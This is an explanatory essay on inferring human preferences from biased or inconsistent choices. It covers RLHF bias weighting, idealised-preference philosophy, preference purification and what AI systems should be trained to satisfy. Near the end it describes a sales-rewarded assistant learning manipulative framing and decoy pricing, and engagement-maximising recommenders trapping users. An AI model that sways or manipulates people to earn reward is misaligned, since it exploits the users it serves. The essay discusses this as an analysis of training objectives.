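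The same calculation goes wrong if the observer assumes the wrong bias. An observer who assumed no discounting would see Alice eat donuts and conclude that the cafe was worth less than 10. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than not learning from the person at all.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023), in *On the sensitivity of reward inference to misspecified human models*, studied how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the reward. Under further assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This second result is the better guide for an analyst with a decent model, since the worst case requires errors in the particular places where they do the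 most harm. But an analyst who can't observe what people truly want can't directly measure the model's error either.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

In chatbot training, modelling every bias that might affect an annotator is impractical. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to flag comparisons that look biased, and then train less on those. They do this with β, which developers normally fix at 1 for every comparison. In their method, each comparison gets its own value:

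β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

D is the language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so a comparison with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05.

Suppose four annotators compare a correct answer with a biased one, and three choose the biased answer. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting score for the biased answer is 1.10 higher than the correct answer's. If the language model gives the three suspect choices a D of 0.5 and the careful annotator's choice a D of 0.3, that one choice outweighs the other three, and the correct answer's score is about 2.6 higher.

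The method discounts a biased choice but doesn't reverse it. If all four annotators had chosen the biased answer, training would still favour that answer, but more slowly, so the method needs some annotators to avoid the mistake. This is also why D describes the choice and not the question. When Horter and colleagues reduced β for every answer to a question likely to provoke bias, the benefit vanished, because they were also discounting the choices of people who had got it right.

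They tested the method on two sets of questions written to provoke biases. One has 205 questions covering eight biases, prepared with a psychologist and a medical data expert. The other has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. In the Linda problem, a typical example, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

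Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated the labels without annotators, usually marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the chatbot gave the correct answer to new questions from the larger set.

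| Correct to biased labels | β fixed at 1 (%) | β adjusted for bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

Before any of this training, the chatbot gave the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time. The adjusted method improved on that even when five labels in six were wrong, and it didn't significantly change the chatbot's score on a separate test of truthfulness. Setting β to another fixed value or a random one didn't prevent the collapse.

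The smaller set gives weaker support, partly because it had only 21 questions. Accuracy was 49.2 percent with the adjusted method and about 10 percent without it, but guessing between two answers would score 50 percent. On these questions, the method kept the chatbot from learning the biased answers without teaching it the correct ones.

The method's success depends almost entirely on how well the language model detects bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the chatbot's score improved by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. For the four types it detected less than 55 percent of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues compared their method with other values of β, but not with a reward model trained on the language model's own verdicts, so it isn't clear how much the simulated annotators contributed.

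They also tested a less accurate detector by adding random errors to its estimates. Even when its accuracy fell from 83 to 57 percent, the changes in β helped the correct answers more than they hurt them. But they only recalculated β and didn't retrain the chatbot. Random errors are also the mildest kind. If a detector consistently mistook one group's considered opinions for bias, those opinions wouldn't influence the chatbot however much data the developer collected.

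In the larger experiment, the detector did make consistent errors of this sort. For some types of bias, it tended to mark the correct answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type to find where this happened, then reversed the detector's results for those types. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that no amount of unlabelled behaviour could reveal the direction of such errors.

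Whoever wrote the answer key therefore decides which preferences count as mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where the popular answer is wrong whatever anyone wants. It is much weaker for the Allais gambles, where many people keep their choices after hearing the argument against them. Building a detector to flag those choices would mean accepting Savage's view that they are mistakes. Most comparisons between chatbot replies, such as a blunt answer and a tactful one, have no answer key.

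### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also influence how people answer before collecting their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) chose a preference model and then tried to get people to answer in the way it assumes, without changing what they want.

Participants compared short drives by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Two drives can be compared by their partial return, which is the points collected during each drive, or by their regret, which is how far each drive fell short of the best possible decisions.

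Partial return and regret can rank the same two drives differently. Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from its destination. One drive takes three moves, picks up a coin and ends 11 moves away. The other takes three moves straight towards the destination and ends 7 moves away. The first has the higher partial return, −2 against −3. But the vehicle can then earn at most 39 more points, for a total of 37, while after the second drive it can reach a total of 40. If there are no other coins worth collecting, the first drive has a regret of 3 and the second has none. A developer who assumes partial return when people are judging by regret will conclude that they like making detours for coins.

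Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model:

- Showing people each drive's partial return or regret while they compared the drives. Between 39 and 43 people in each group took part, and the answers moved significantly towards whichever quantity they saw. Real developers couldn't do this, because they would have to know the reward function already.
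- Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities. With 10 people per group, this also worked for both. When people then moved on to a different game, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, which participants found more tiring to apply.
- Changing only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect on how well regret fitted the answers. Each group had 9 people.

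Answers that fit the preference model better usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. When people learned to judge by partial return and then compared drives in the same game, their answers fitted partial return much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from partial returns. Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to make people consider where each path might lead moved their answers significantly towards regret instead.

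The method needs a suitable model as well as cooperative people. In the experiment with a second game, untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return. A developer who trains people to use partial return may therefore be replacing a good way of judging with a worse one because partial return is easier to compute. Training also makes the usual test of a preference model unreliable, because once people have learned to follow a rule, their answers are no longer evidence that they would have judged that way without training.

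The method has limited immediate use for chatbots because most annotators compare single replies, for which the different preference models are largely equivalent. It could become more useful when annotators judge long conversations or tasks with many steps. An annotator might then be unsure whether to reward a good result or the good decisions that usually lead to one, and a clearer question would help. The developer chooses which of these to ask about, and the annotator still decides which conversation does better by that measure.

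On the grid, it is safe to claim that people's underlying wants stay the same, because the researchers told everyone what each move, coin and destination was worth. Annotators of chatbot replies have no such list, and training them to judge by a rule might also change what they care about. Armstrong and Mindermann propose treating a system as having overridden someone's wants if it has put that person in a situation where their own behaviour serves those wants badly. Checking this requires knowing what the person originally wanted, which is what the developer was trying to learn.

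## Whether idealised or actual preferences should count

Even an analyst who could perfectly separate people's wants from their mistakes would have to decide how far to idealise those wants. Suppose a dinner guest asks for the mushroom soup, not knowing that the mushrooms are poisonous. A decent host would follow the guest's idealised preference and serve something else, and the guest would be grateful. Now suppose the guest asks for a third slice of cake. The guest knows what sugar does to people and would refuse the cake only after spending an hour vividly imagining diabetes. The host could treat this idealised preference as what the guest really wants, but the guest might reasonably object.

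### Philosophers who count only improved preferences

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those revealed by people's behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions that get in the way of rational choice. A person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that society should try to satisfy only true preferences. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. He needed a separate argument for this, because a malicious person can be well informed and think clearly. He argued that general goodwill towards people doesn't commit us to helping them hurt others.

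The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for individual desires in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. The person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Information counts as available if the science of the day accepts it, publicly accessible evidence supports it or logic establishes it. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, although it involves no therapist and no praise, blame or argument about values. A desire is rational if it would survive or arise from the process, and irrational if the process would extinguish it. Someone who has avoided dogs since being bitten as a child might lose the aversion by repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite. If the aversion persisted anyway, Brandt would count it as rational.

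Harsanyi and Brandt consider what a person would want after their preferences are idealised, which may be largely unrelated to what the person needs beforehand. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, imagines someone who would lose all desire to read and learn if they already had all publicly available information. Reading could still benefit that person now, while they lack the information.

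Peter Railton's 1986 definition avoids this problem by making the improved self an adviser. The adviser has full and vivid knowledge of the person and their present circumstances, makes no errors of thought, and always sees the best means to an end. The person's good is what this adviser would want the actual person to want or pursue. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, whether or not he wanted any himself.

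### Whether anyone could be the ideal adviser

Lonnie's adviser needs to know only a little medicine, but an adviser who had to compare whole lives would need to know what each is like to live. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single person could know this. Descriptions aren't enough, because some experiences can't be conveyed to people who haven't had them. The adviser could try living the lives one after another, but some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Someone who remembers a career in Paris can't find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community with no idea of the alternatives. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to say how anyone would react to so many memories at once. An adviser who had sampled far richer lives might even see the actual person as most of us would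 see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's character is also an obstacle to being fully informed. What people learn from an experience depends on whether they are timid or bold, solitary or sociable, and nobody can be all of these at once. If the adviser keeps the actual person's character, the adviser will fail to grasp some of the information. If the adviser acquires whatever traits are needed to appreciate every life, the adviser becomes somebody else, and it is unclear why the actual person should care what somebody else recommends.

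David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that even a modest amount of information can affect people differently depending on how they receive it. The same facts about a war can reach someone as statistics, photographs or a story, and each may change their desires in a different way. The order of the facts may matter too. Brandt's requirement that the information be ideally vivid doesn't determine which presentation to use, so full information may lead to several preferences instead of one. Vividness can also destroy desires that nobody would call irrational. In an example from Allan Gibbard, someone who vividly pictured other diners' digestion would no longer want to eat in company.

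The objection about impossible knowledge is strongest against a theory that tries to rank every life a person could lead. An analyst usually has to compare only a few options, so the adviser needs to know only what is relevant to them. This reply works for Lonnie's drink and most medical treatments, but less well for decisions about whether to have children or emigrate, which can change what the person cares about.

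Defenders of idealised preferences can answer the problem of order by counting one option as better only if the person would prefer it regardless of the order and medium in which they received the information. They would then have to accept that some options cannot be ranked against each other.

It is harder to say why idealised preferences should have authority over the actual person. Railton thought that nothing could be good for people if it could not engage them, and most people do care what they would want for themselves if they knew more. Sobel later gave a better reason for some idealisation, which is that people want things for what they actually are. The guest who asks for the soup wants a harmless dish, and the soup isn't one. This reason justifies correcting false beliefs about the options. It gives much less support for an hour of imagining diabetes, and almost none for giving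 the adviser a different character. Thoma sets a similar condition, that to represent the actual person, idealised preferences should come from good reasoning that starts with the person's current interests and leaves the fundamental ones unchanged.

### Recovering welfare from inconsistent choices

Economists usually attempt a smaller idealisation, which Hausman calls preference purification. They try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, attention, information or self-control.

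The best-known version comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudges, changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. In their main example, cafeteria customers tend to take whichever dish is most prominent. The director can't give them what they would choose on their own, because every arrangement of the counter influences them. Sunstein and Thaler therefore want the director to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", meaning by the choices customers would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. However, they give no general method for working out what those choices would be.

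Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein offer a more systematic approach. They describe each decision by a set of options A and a frame f, and assume that choices result from an underlying preference that is independent of the frame and a rule of thumb that depends on it. An analyst who knows the rule of thumb can infer the preference from the choices. Suppose a counter has cake, fruit and soup, and a customer looks only at the two dishes at the front and takes the better one. With cake and fruit at the front, the customer takes cake, and with fruit and soup at the front, the customer takes fruit. The choices look inconsistent because all three dishes were available both times, but they show that the customer prefers cake to fruit and fruit to soup. If the analyst is wrong about the rule of thumb, the inferred ranking may be wrong too.

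Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to assume less. They first discard any choice that is clearly a mistake. Thoma's example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie, not knowing that it contains no meat. They then count x as unambiguously better than y if, in the remaining choices, the person never chooses y when x is available. They treat everything else about the occasion, such as the position of the dishes, as an ancillary condition, which may affect choices but has no bearing on welfare.

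To see how much this rule leaves unranked, suppose a customer chooses between two dishes at a time and sees each pair twice, with a different dish at the front each time.

| Dishes on offer | Choice with the first at the front | Choice with the second at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake, yoghurt | Cake | Yoghurt |
| Fruit, yoghurt | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake, liquorice | Cake | Cake |
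| Fruit, liquorice | Fruit | Fruit |
| Yoghurt, liquorice | Yoghurt | Yoghurt |

The rule ranks four of the six pairs. Liquorice is worse than everything else, and fruit is better than yoghurt. Cake is not ranked against fruit or yoghurt, but it can't be equally as good as both, because fruit is better than yoghurt. The director learns not to bother with liquorice, but not whether to put the cake or the fruit at the front. The same will happen with any such dataset, because the display can change the customer's choice only for pairs that the rule leaves unranked.

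Discarding mistakes helps a little. Suppose the customer took cake over yoghurt only because the yoghurt looked like mayonnaise. Without that choice, fruit is better than yoghurt and yoghurt is better than cake, but fruit and cake are still unranked, because the rule considers only choices in which both were available.

The rule can leave wide gaps in a person's ranking. If a student would value a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, the rule can't rank the mug against any amount in between. It also treats random errors as ambiguity. Someone who takes the better of two dishes 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of doing so 20 times in a row, and a single mistake removes the ranking, so collecting more data can leave the analyst with fewer rankings.

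Bernheim regards the gaps as an honest acknowledgement of what we can't learn from choices. Thoma agrees and considers the rule a plausible way to defer to people whose choices are inconsistent. The rule gives them some protection from an analyst who is too sure of what they want, but an analyst with strong views could still get a more complete ranking by readily dismissing choices as mistakes.

### The inner rational agent

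Infante and colleagues argue that purification needs latent preferences, the ones a person would reveal without errors, to be context-free, and that such preferences may not exist. In Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria example, the display changes what customers choose. If it still changed their choices after every error had been removed, the director would have one standard favouring cake and another favouring fruit, and purification would not have helped. Infante and colleagues find that proponents of purification assume latent preferences are context-free without defending that assumption.

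In some cases, the assumption is harmless. When energy suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so we can call these choices mistakes without examining anyone's psychology. But we can't rank cake against fruit by comparing bills. Purifiers claim to respect people's own judgments, so they can't substitute an objective ranking, such as one based on nutrition. They have to assume that the customer could reach a consistent ranking by reasoning correctly.

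Infante and colleagues call this assumed capacity the inner rational agent. They say purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Lapses of attention keep information from reaching the agent, limited cognitive ability garbles its calculations, and weak self-control stops its decisions from being carried out. Purifiers try to work out what the agent would have done if the shell had worked properly. But psychologists explain choices through attention, memory and feeling, and have found no separate faculty that produces consistent preferences. One theory divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect the deliberate kind to rank everything by itself, as the inner agent would have to, because it evolved later and seems to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

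Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, an ordinary customer who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is more prominent, and would even pay a little extra for it. SuperReasoner is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer, the self-control of Gandhi and all the information in existence. He is otherwise the same as Joe, including in his tastes and feelings. By Sunstein and Thaler's standard, SuperReasoner's choices should reveal what Joe really wants, so the question is whether SuperReasoner will ignore the position of the cake.

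He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He also knows that a dish's position is no reason to think it more valuable. If reasoning showed him that fruit was better, he would take the fruit. But there may be no correct way to weigh a little health against a little pleasure, in which case more intelligence wouldn't help him decide. He still has Joe's inclination to take the more prominent dish, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of reasoning that he would violate by acting on it. His choices may therefore depend on the display, as Joe's do.

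If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and nobody could find out which one he would make up. Joe can hardly already have a preference that an imaginary person would have to invent. The threat of a money pump isn't a reason to require a complete ranking either, since people can avoid being exploited without one.

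The argument is a convincing counterexample to the claim that removing errors always removes context effects, but it doesn't show how often those effects would remain. If Joe had diabetes, the case for fruit could be strong enough that SuperReasoner would skip the cake wherever it was displayed. The thought experiment applies best when each option has some merit and neither is much better, which is also when the display is most likely to influence people.

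Infante and colleagues would accept a less ambitious use of the same methods, which they call regularisation. An economist who models unemployment by location has to assign every worker one home, although some people have two and others have none. This is useful even though it doesn't show where those people really live. Similarly, a doctor who has to act for an unconscious patient could adjust the patient's earlier answers to fit expected utility theory, as Bleichrodt and colleagues propose. But the doctor couldn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

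### Defences of purification

Hausman replied that we can often tell what somebody would prefer without assuming any inner agent. In his version of the story, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This is enough to conclude that he would choose fruit if he were thinking clearly. Hausman also treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person, so purified preferences can be useful even if they are imperfect.

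Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer that Joe's regret depends on context too. He regrets the cake when he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror. But if he had decided to bring too little money to the cafeteria for cake, he might have regretted that decision while eating the cheaper fruit. He values health, small pleasures and some spontaneity, and he weighs them differently in different places. Asking him which setting brings out his true self won't help if his answer also depends on where we ask.

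This rejoinder depends on the regrets being roughly balanced, which an analyst could check. If Joe regrets cake for days and never thinks about the fruit again, or if he pays for a lunch delivery to avoid the cafeteria, Hausman's interpretation looks better. If he complains equally about both, there is little reason to favour the preference he has at the mirror over the one he has in the cafeteria. Hausman's method therefore works for some people and some choices, but it needs much more information than a record of what they bought.

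Purifiers can also avoid the inner agent by defining rationality in terms of how a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how they arose. Philosophers call this structural rationality. It rules out contradictory beliefs and cyclic preferences, and requires people to intend whatever they believe is necessary for their goals. A person's purified preferences are then the ones they would have if they met these requirements but were otherwise as similar as possible to how they are now. No part of the person's mind needs to contain these preferences already.

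Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, knows that the choice is up to him, and still intends to take the cake. He could become consistent either by intending to take the fruit instead or by giving up the intention to stay healthy. Each repair changes one intention, so similarity to his actual intentions doesn't alone determine which to use. A purifier can break the tie with common knowledge, such as that health is usually good for people. Using such knowledge is more plausible if purified preferences are evidence of welfare, because other evidence can then count too.

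In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that such ties are a serious problem because many people's desires are vague or don't determine how to weigh one consideration against another. One of Thoma's examples is a person comparing three flats.

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

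The person prefers whichever of two flats is better in more respects. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so the preferences form a cycle. Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle, but each reversal puts a different flat at the top. If the person comes to prefer E to C, the ranking is E, D, C. If they come to prefer C to D, it is C, E, D, and if they come to prefer D to E, it is D, C, E.

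Thoma grants for the sake of argument that rationality requires this person to settle on one of these rankings, but considers it a fallacy to conclude that one of them already measures the person's welfare. Until the person settles the matter, there may be no fact about which flat is best for them. An analyst who decides in favour of health or a shorter commute is no longer just deferring to the person. Thoma accepts that this can be justified, but thinks that the analyst should admit to adding a value and that the choice of value should be open to democratic control. The alternative is to leave some options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do.

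Abrahamson (2023), in *Permissible preference purification*, concedes that true preferences may depend on context, but denies that economists must therefore abandon them as a standard. Whether an analyst may correct a context-dependent choice depends on why the choice varies with context. Suppose one customer takes the cake at the front because the fruit is out of sight, while another sees both, can't decide, and takes the cake because it is at the front. Correcting the first customer's choice seems reasonable, since they would have taken the fruit if they had seen it. The second customer made no mistake. Both buy the cake, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as where each of them looked or what they say when someone points out the fruit.

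### Four axioms that conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, present the difficulty as an impossibility result. They identify four axioms that connect what people choose with what is better for them:

- Normative individualism: an option can be better for a person only if the person chooses it in at least one context, and must be better if the person chooses it in every context.
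- Behavioural context-independence: the person makes the same choice in every context.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for the person is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, whatever the person chooses is better for them.

The exact wording of these conditions comes from a later article by Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*. The axioms are consistent with one another if behaviour is context-independent. If a customer chooses fruit over cake wherever the dishes are placed, then by normative individualism the customer is better off with fruit. Fruit is therefore better in every context, and the customer always chooses what is better.

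Suppose the customer takes whichever dish is at the front. Consumer sovereignty then implies that whichever dish is at the front is better, which contradicts normative context-independence, so an economist has to give up one of the two axioms. Normative individualism can't settle which axiom to give up, because the customer chooses each dish in some context, so either dish could be better. Purifiers keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that this choice has limited justification when people's behaviour depends on context, and conclude that there might be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices.

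The impossibility result is less damaging than its name suggests, because purifiers never accepted consumer sovereignty. They aim to correct some of people's choices. They can consistently hold that fruit is always better for this customer, but the axioms give them no reason to choose fruit over cake.

The later article also compares the problem with voting, treating Joe's preferences in different contexts like the preferences of different voters. Suppose he ranks cake above fruit above yoghurt at noon, yoghurt above cake above fruit in the afternoon, and fruit above yoghurt above cake in the evening. A majority vote among his contexts then produces a cycle, as it can among people. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy four modest conditions together. The conditions are that the method always produces a complete and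 transitive ranking, respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, and doesn't let one voter decide everything.

Purifiers in effect give up the last condition, because they let the ranking Joe would have when thinking clearly override all the others. Bernheim and Rangel give up completeness and require something close to unanimity among contexts. Both responses are reasonable, but neither follows from Joe's choices, so the economist has to decide which condition matters least.

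### Valuing the opportunity to choose

Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, proposes an opportunity criterion instead of trying to work out which option is best for a person. Under this criterion, a person is better off whenever their set of options expands, whatever they would choose from it. Joe gains if the cafeteria adds fruit to a menu that had only cake, even if his preference between them changes every day, because he can get whichever he wants at the time. Sugden treats people as responsible for their past, present and future choices, including ones they would not make today.

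Sugden also differs from most welfare economists in his audience. They advise a planner who wants to improve people's lives and so needs to know what would improve them. He addresses citizens and, following the social contract tradition, asks what institutions each of them has reason to accept. Citizens who know their choices are sometimes inconsistent might still want public officials to respect those choices, much as a client can want a lawyer to follow instructions without first checking whether they are wise.

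The criterion leaves even more unranked than Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Four dishes can form 15 different menus, which make 105 pairs. Only 50 of those pairs have one menu that contains everything in the other and something more. The criterion doesn't rank a menu of cake and yoghurt against one of fruit alone. It also doesn't rank the cafeteria director's two displays, since both offer the same dishes. She still has to put something at the front, even if, as Sugden might well reply, she has no business deciding what Joe should eat.

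A more serious objection is that the criterion leaves people exposed to manipulation. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* contrasts a baker who puts her nicest cakes in the window with a supermarket that uses artificial scents to change shoppers' moods. Most people would accept the first and many would resent the second, but the criterion doesn't distinguish between them because both leave shoppers with the same options. A seller who adds a decoy even makes the customer better off under the criterion, because the customer then has more options. The criterion also offers no help to people who struggle with addiction and don't want the opportunity to relapse.

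Laws against fraud deal with part of this problem, since a customer who pays for one thing and gets another never had the option they thought they had. These laws don't cover the scent or the decoy, because every description in those cases is accurate.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a compromise called consumer autonomy, under which an economist may treat someone's choice as showing what is better for them only if they know what is influencing it. For example, a voter might support a politician whose team has artificially increased his visibility on social media, without realising that the visibility affects their vote. The economist would tell the voter about this influence rather than try to calculate how an ideal voter would have voted. A cafeteria could likewise put up a sign telling Joe that people tend to take whatever is at the front. If he still takes the cake, his choice deserves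 more weight than before. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev don't consider this knowledge sufficient, however, because smokers who want to quit may know how a craving influences them and still wish that it didn't.

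## What an AI system should be trained to satisfy

A cafeteria director has to pick one display for all her customers, but an AI assistant can choose different words for each user, record what happens and adjust. If developers reward it whenever people accept what it offers, training will favour any wording that sways them. If they reward it according to an inferred utility, it gets no reward merely for swaying people, but any error in the inference becomes part of its goal.

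### Rewarding choices or rewarding utility

Suppose a shop's assistant can offer laptop buyers a three-year warranty for $60. One laptop in 20 breaks down in that time and costs $600 to repair, so the warranty saves the average buyer $30 in repairs. The assistant can mention that 1 laptop in 20 breaks down, or that 19 in 20 don't. Suppose 50 percent of customers buy after the breakdown message and 30 percent after the reliability message. The table gives the average reward per customer under different training objectives.

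| Training objective | Breakdown message | Reliability message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each sale | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Utility, if the warranty is worth −$30 to a buyer | −$15 | −$9 |
| Utility, if the warranty is worth $20 to a buyer | $10 | $6 |

An assistant rewarded for sales will learn to use the breakdown message. It could also gain by listing a decoy warranty with the same cover for $90. If the developer infers that the warranty is worth −$30, an assistant trained on utility will use the reliability message or not mention the warranty.

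The figure of −$30 assumes that buyers care only about average costs. Someone with no savings might pay another $50 to avoid the risk of a $600 bill, which would raise the figure to $20. The developer has treated this person's caution as a mistake, so the assistant will steer them away from something they have good reason to buy. The assistant rewarded for sales serves this person better, though only by accident.

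Such errors do more harm when a system searches over many options, because it tends to pick the ones whose utility is most overestimated. Suppose 100 options are equally good for a user, and the errors in their inferred utilities are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 on average, or by about 3.9 if there are 10,000 options. A forecaster can tolerate these errors because they average out across the options.

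A chatbot trained by RLHF can learn to frame things persuasively even if its reward model is context-free. The reward model scores whole replies, including their wording. If annotators tend to prefer the reply with the breakdown message, that reply gets a higher score, and the model doesn't separate the advice from its framing.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recommendation systems that maximise engagement and trap people in compulsive scrolling. A developer who treats every click as a preference will count this as a success. Having an AI agent shop for people may not help, because sellers can aim their framing at the agent instead. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports consumer-choice experiments on such agents and warns that superficial cues can easily sway them.

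### Building in agreed axioms

One response is to copy people's choices less closely. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) distinguish empirical alignment, which fits an AI system to observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which fits it to axioms chosen in advance. They argue that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but bad at following them. They also point out that more data doesn't remove biases that annotators share, or bias from differences between the people who volunteer as annotators and everyone else.

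Their main example is transitivity. People accept it as a principle but often violate it when they have many options to keep track of. A system that copied the resulting cycles would reproduce their confusion. Rodemann and colleagues describe a method that makes cycles impossible. Once someone has chosen A over B and B over C, the program records A over C and never asks about that pair. Ranking 100 options by asking about every pair takes 4,950 questions, but a program that relies on transitivity and orders its questions well needs at most 573.

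The method gives no way to check whether the person would have answered as the program assumed. Suppose someone would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If the program asks about A against B and B against C, it ranks A at the top. Starting with B against C and C against A puts B at the top, and starting with C against A and A against B puts C there. This does little harm to a person who has a ranking and sometimes slips. For someone like the flat-hunter, whose preferences form a cycle, the order of the questions decides which flat the system recommends.

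The experiments on choice mistakes support Rodemann and colleagues on transitivity, since people who had endorsed it usually changed choices that violated it. The case for imposing independence in the same way is much weaker. Axioms also restrict only the form of a ranking, so the assistant that always prefers the message that brings more sales still has transitive preferences.

Rodemann and colleagues also compare two methods for generating text with GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The first method scored higher on resemblance to human writing, by 87 to 83, while the second scored higher on a measure of coherence and variety, by 90 to 82. Human judges preferred the second method, choosing it 66 percent of the time for coherence and 59 percent for fluency. This is a good reason not to treat resemblance to human writing as a measure of quality. But people's observed preferences settled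 which measure was better, so the result hardly counts against learning from preferences.

### Acting on extrapolated wishes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI should likewise act on humanity's volition, which is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where these wishes agree.

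Philosophers' full-information accounts face similar questions about what the improved person would want, but Yudkowsky adds rules for when the answer is unclear. He uses three measures:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself. Someone who would reject a banana if you brought one, and complain if you didn't, has a muddled wish.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

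As any of these increases, the AI should become more reluctant to act, and reasons to act should weaken much faster than reasons to refrain. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant, wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

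These rules would prevent the AI from inventing a preference when someone's improved wishes still depend on framing, but they don't determine what the shop's assistant should do. If a fully informed customer would still buy the warranty after one message and decline it after the other, the assistant has to describe it somehow. Saying nothing isn't neutral if the customer needs to know that the warranty exists.

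Extrapolation also depends on separating what people want from their mistakes. That would be hard even for the AI Yudkowsky imagines, which can read Fred's brain state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice.

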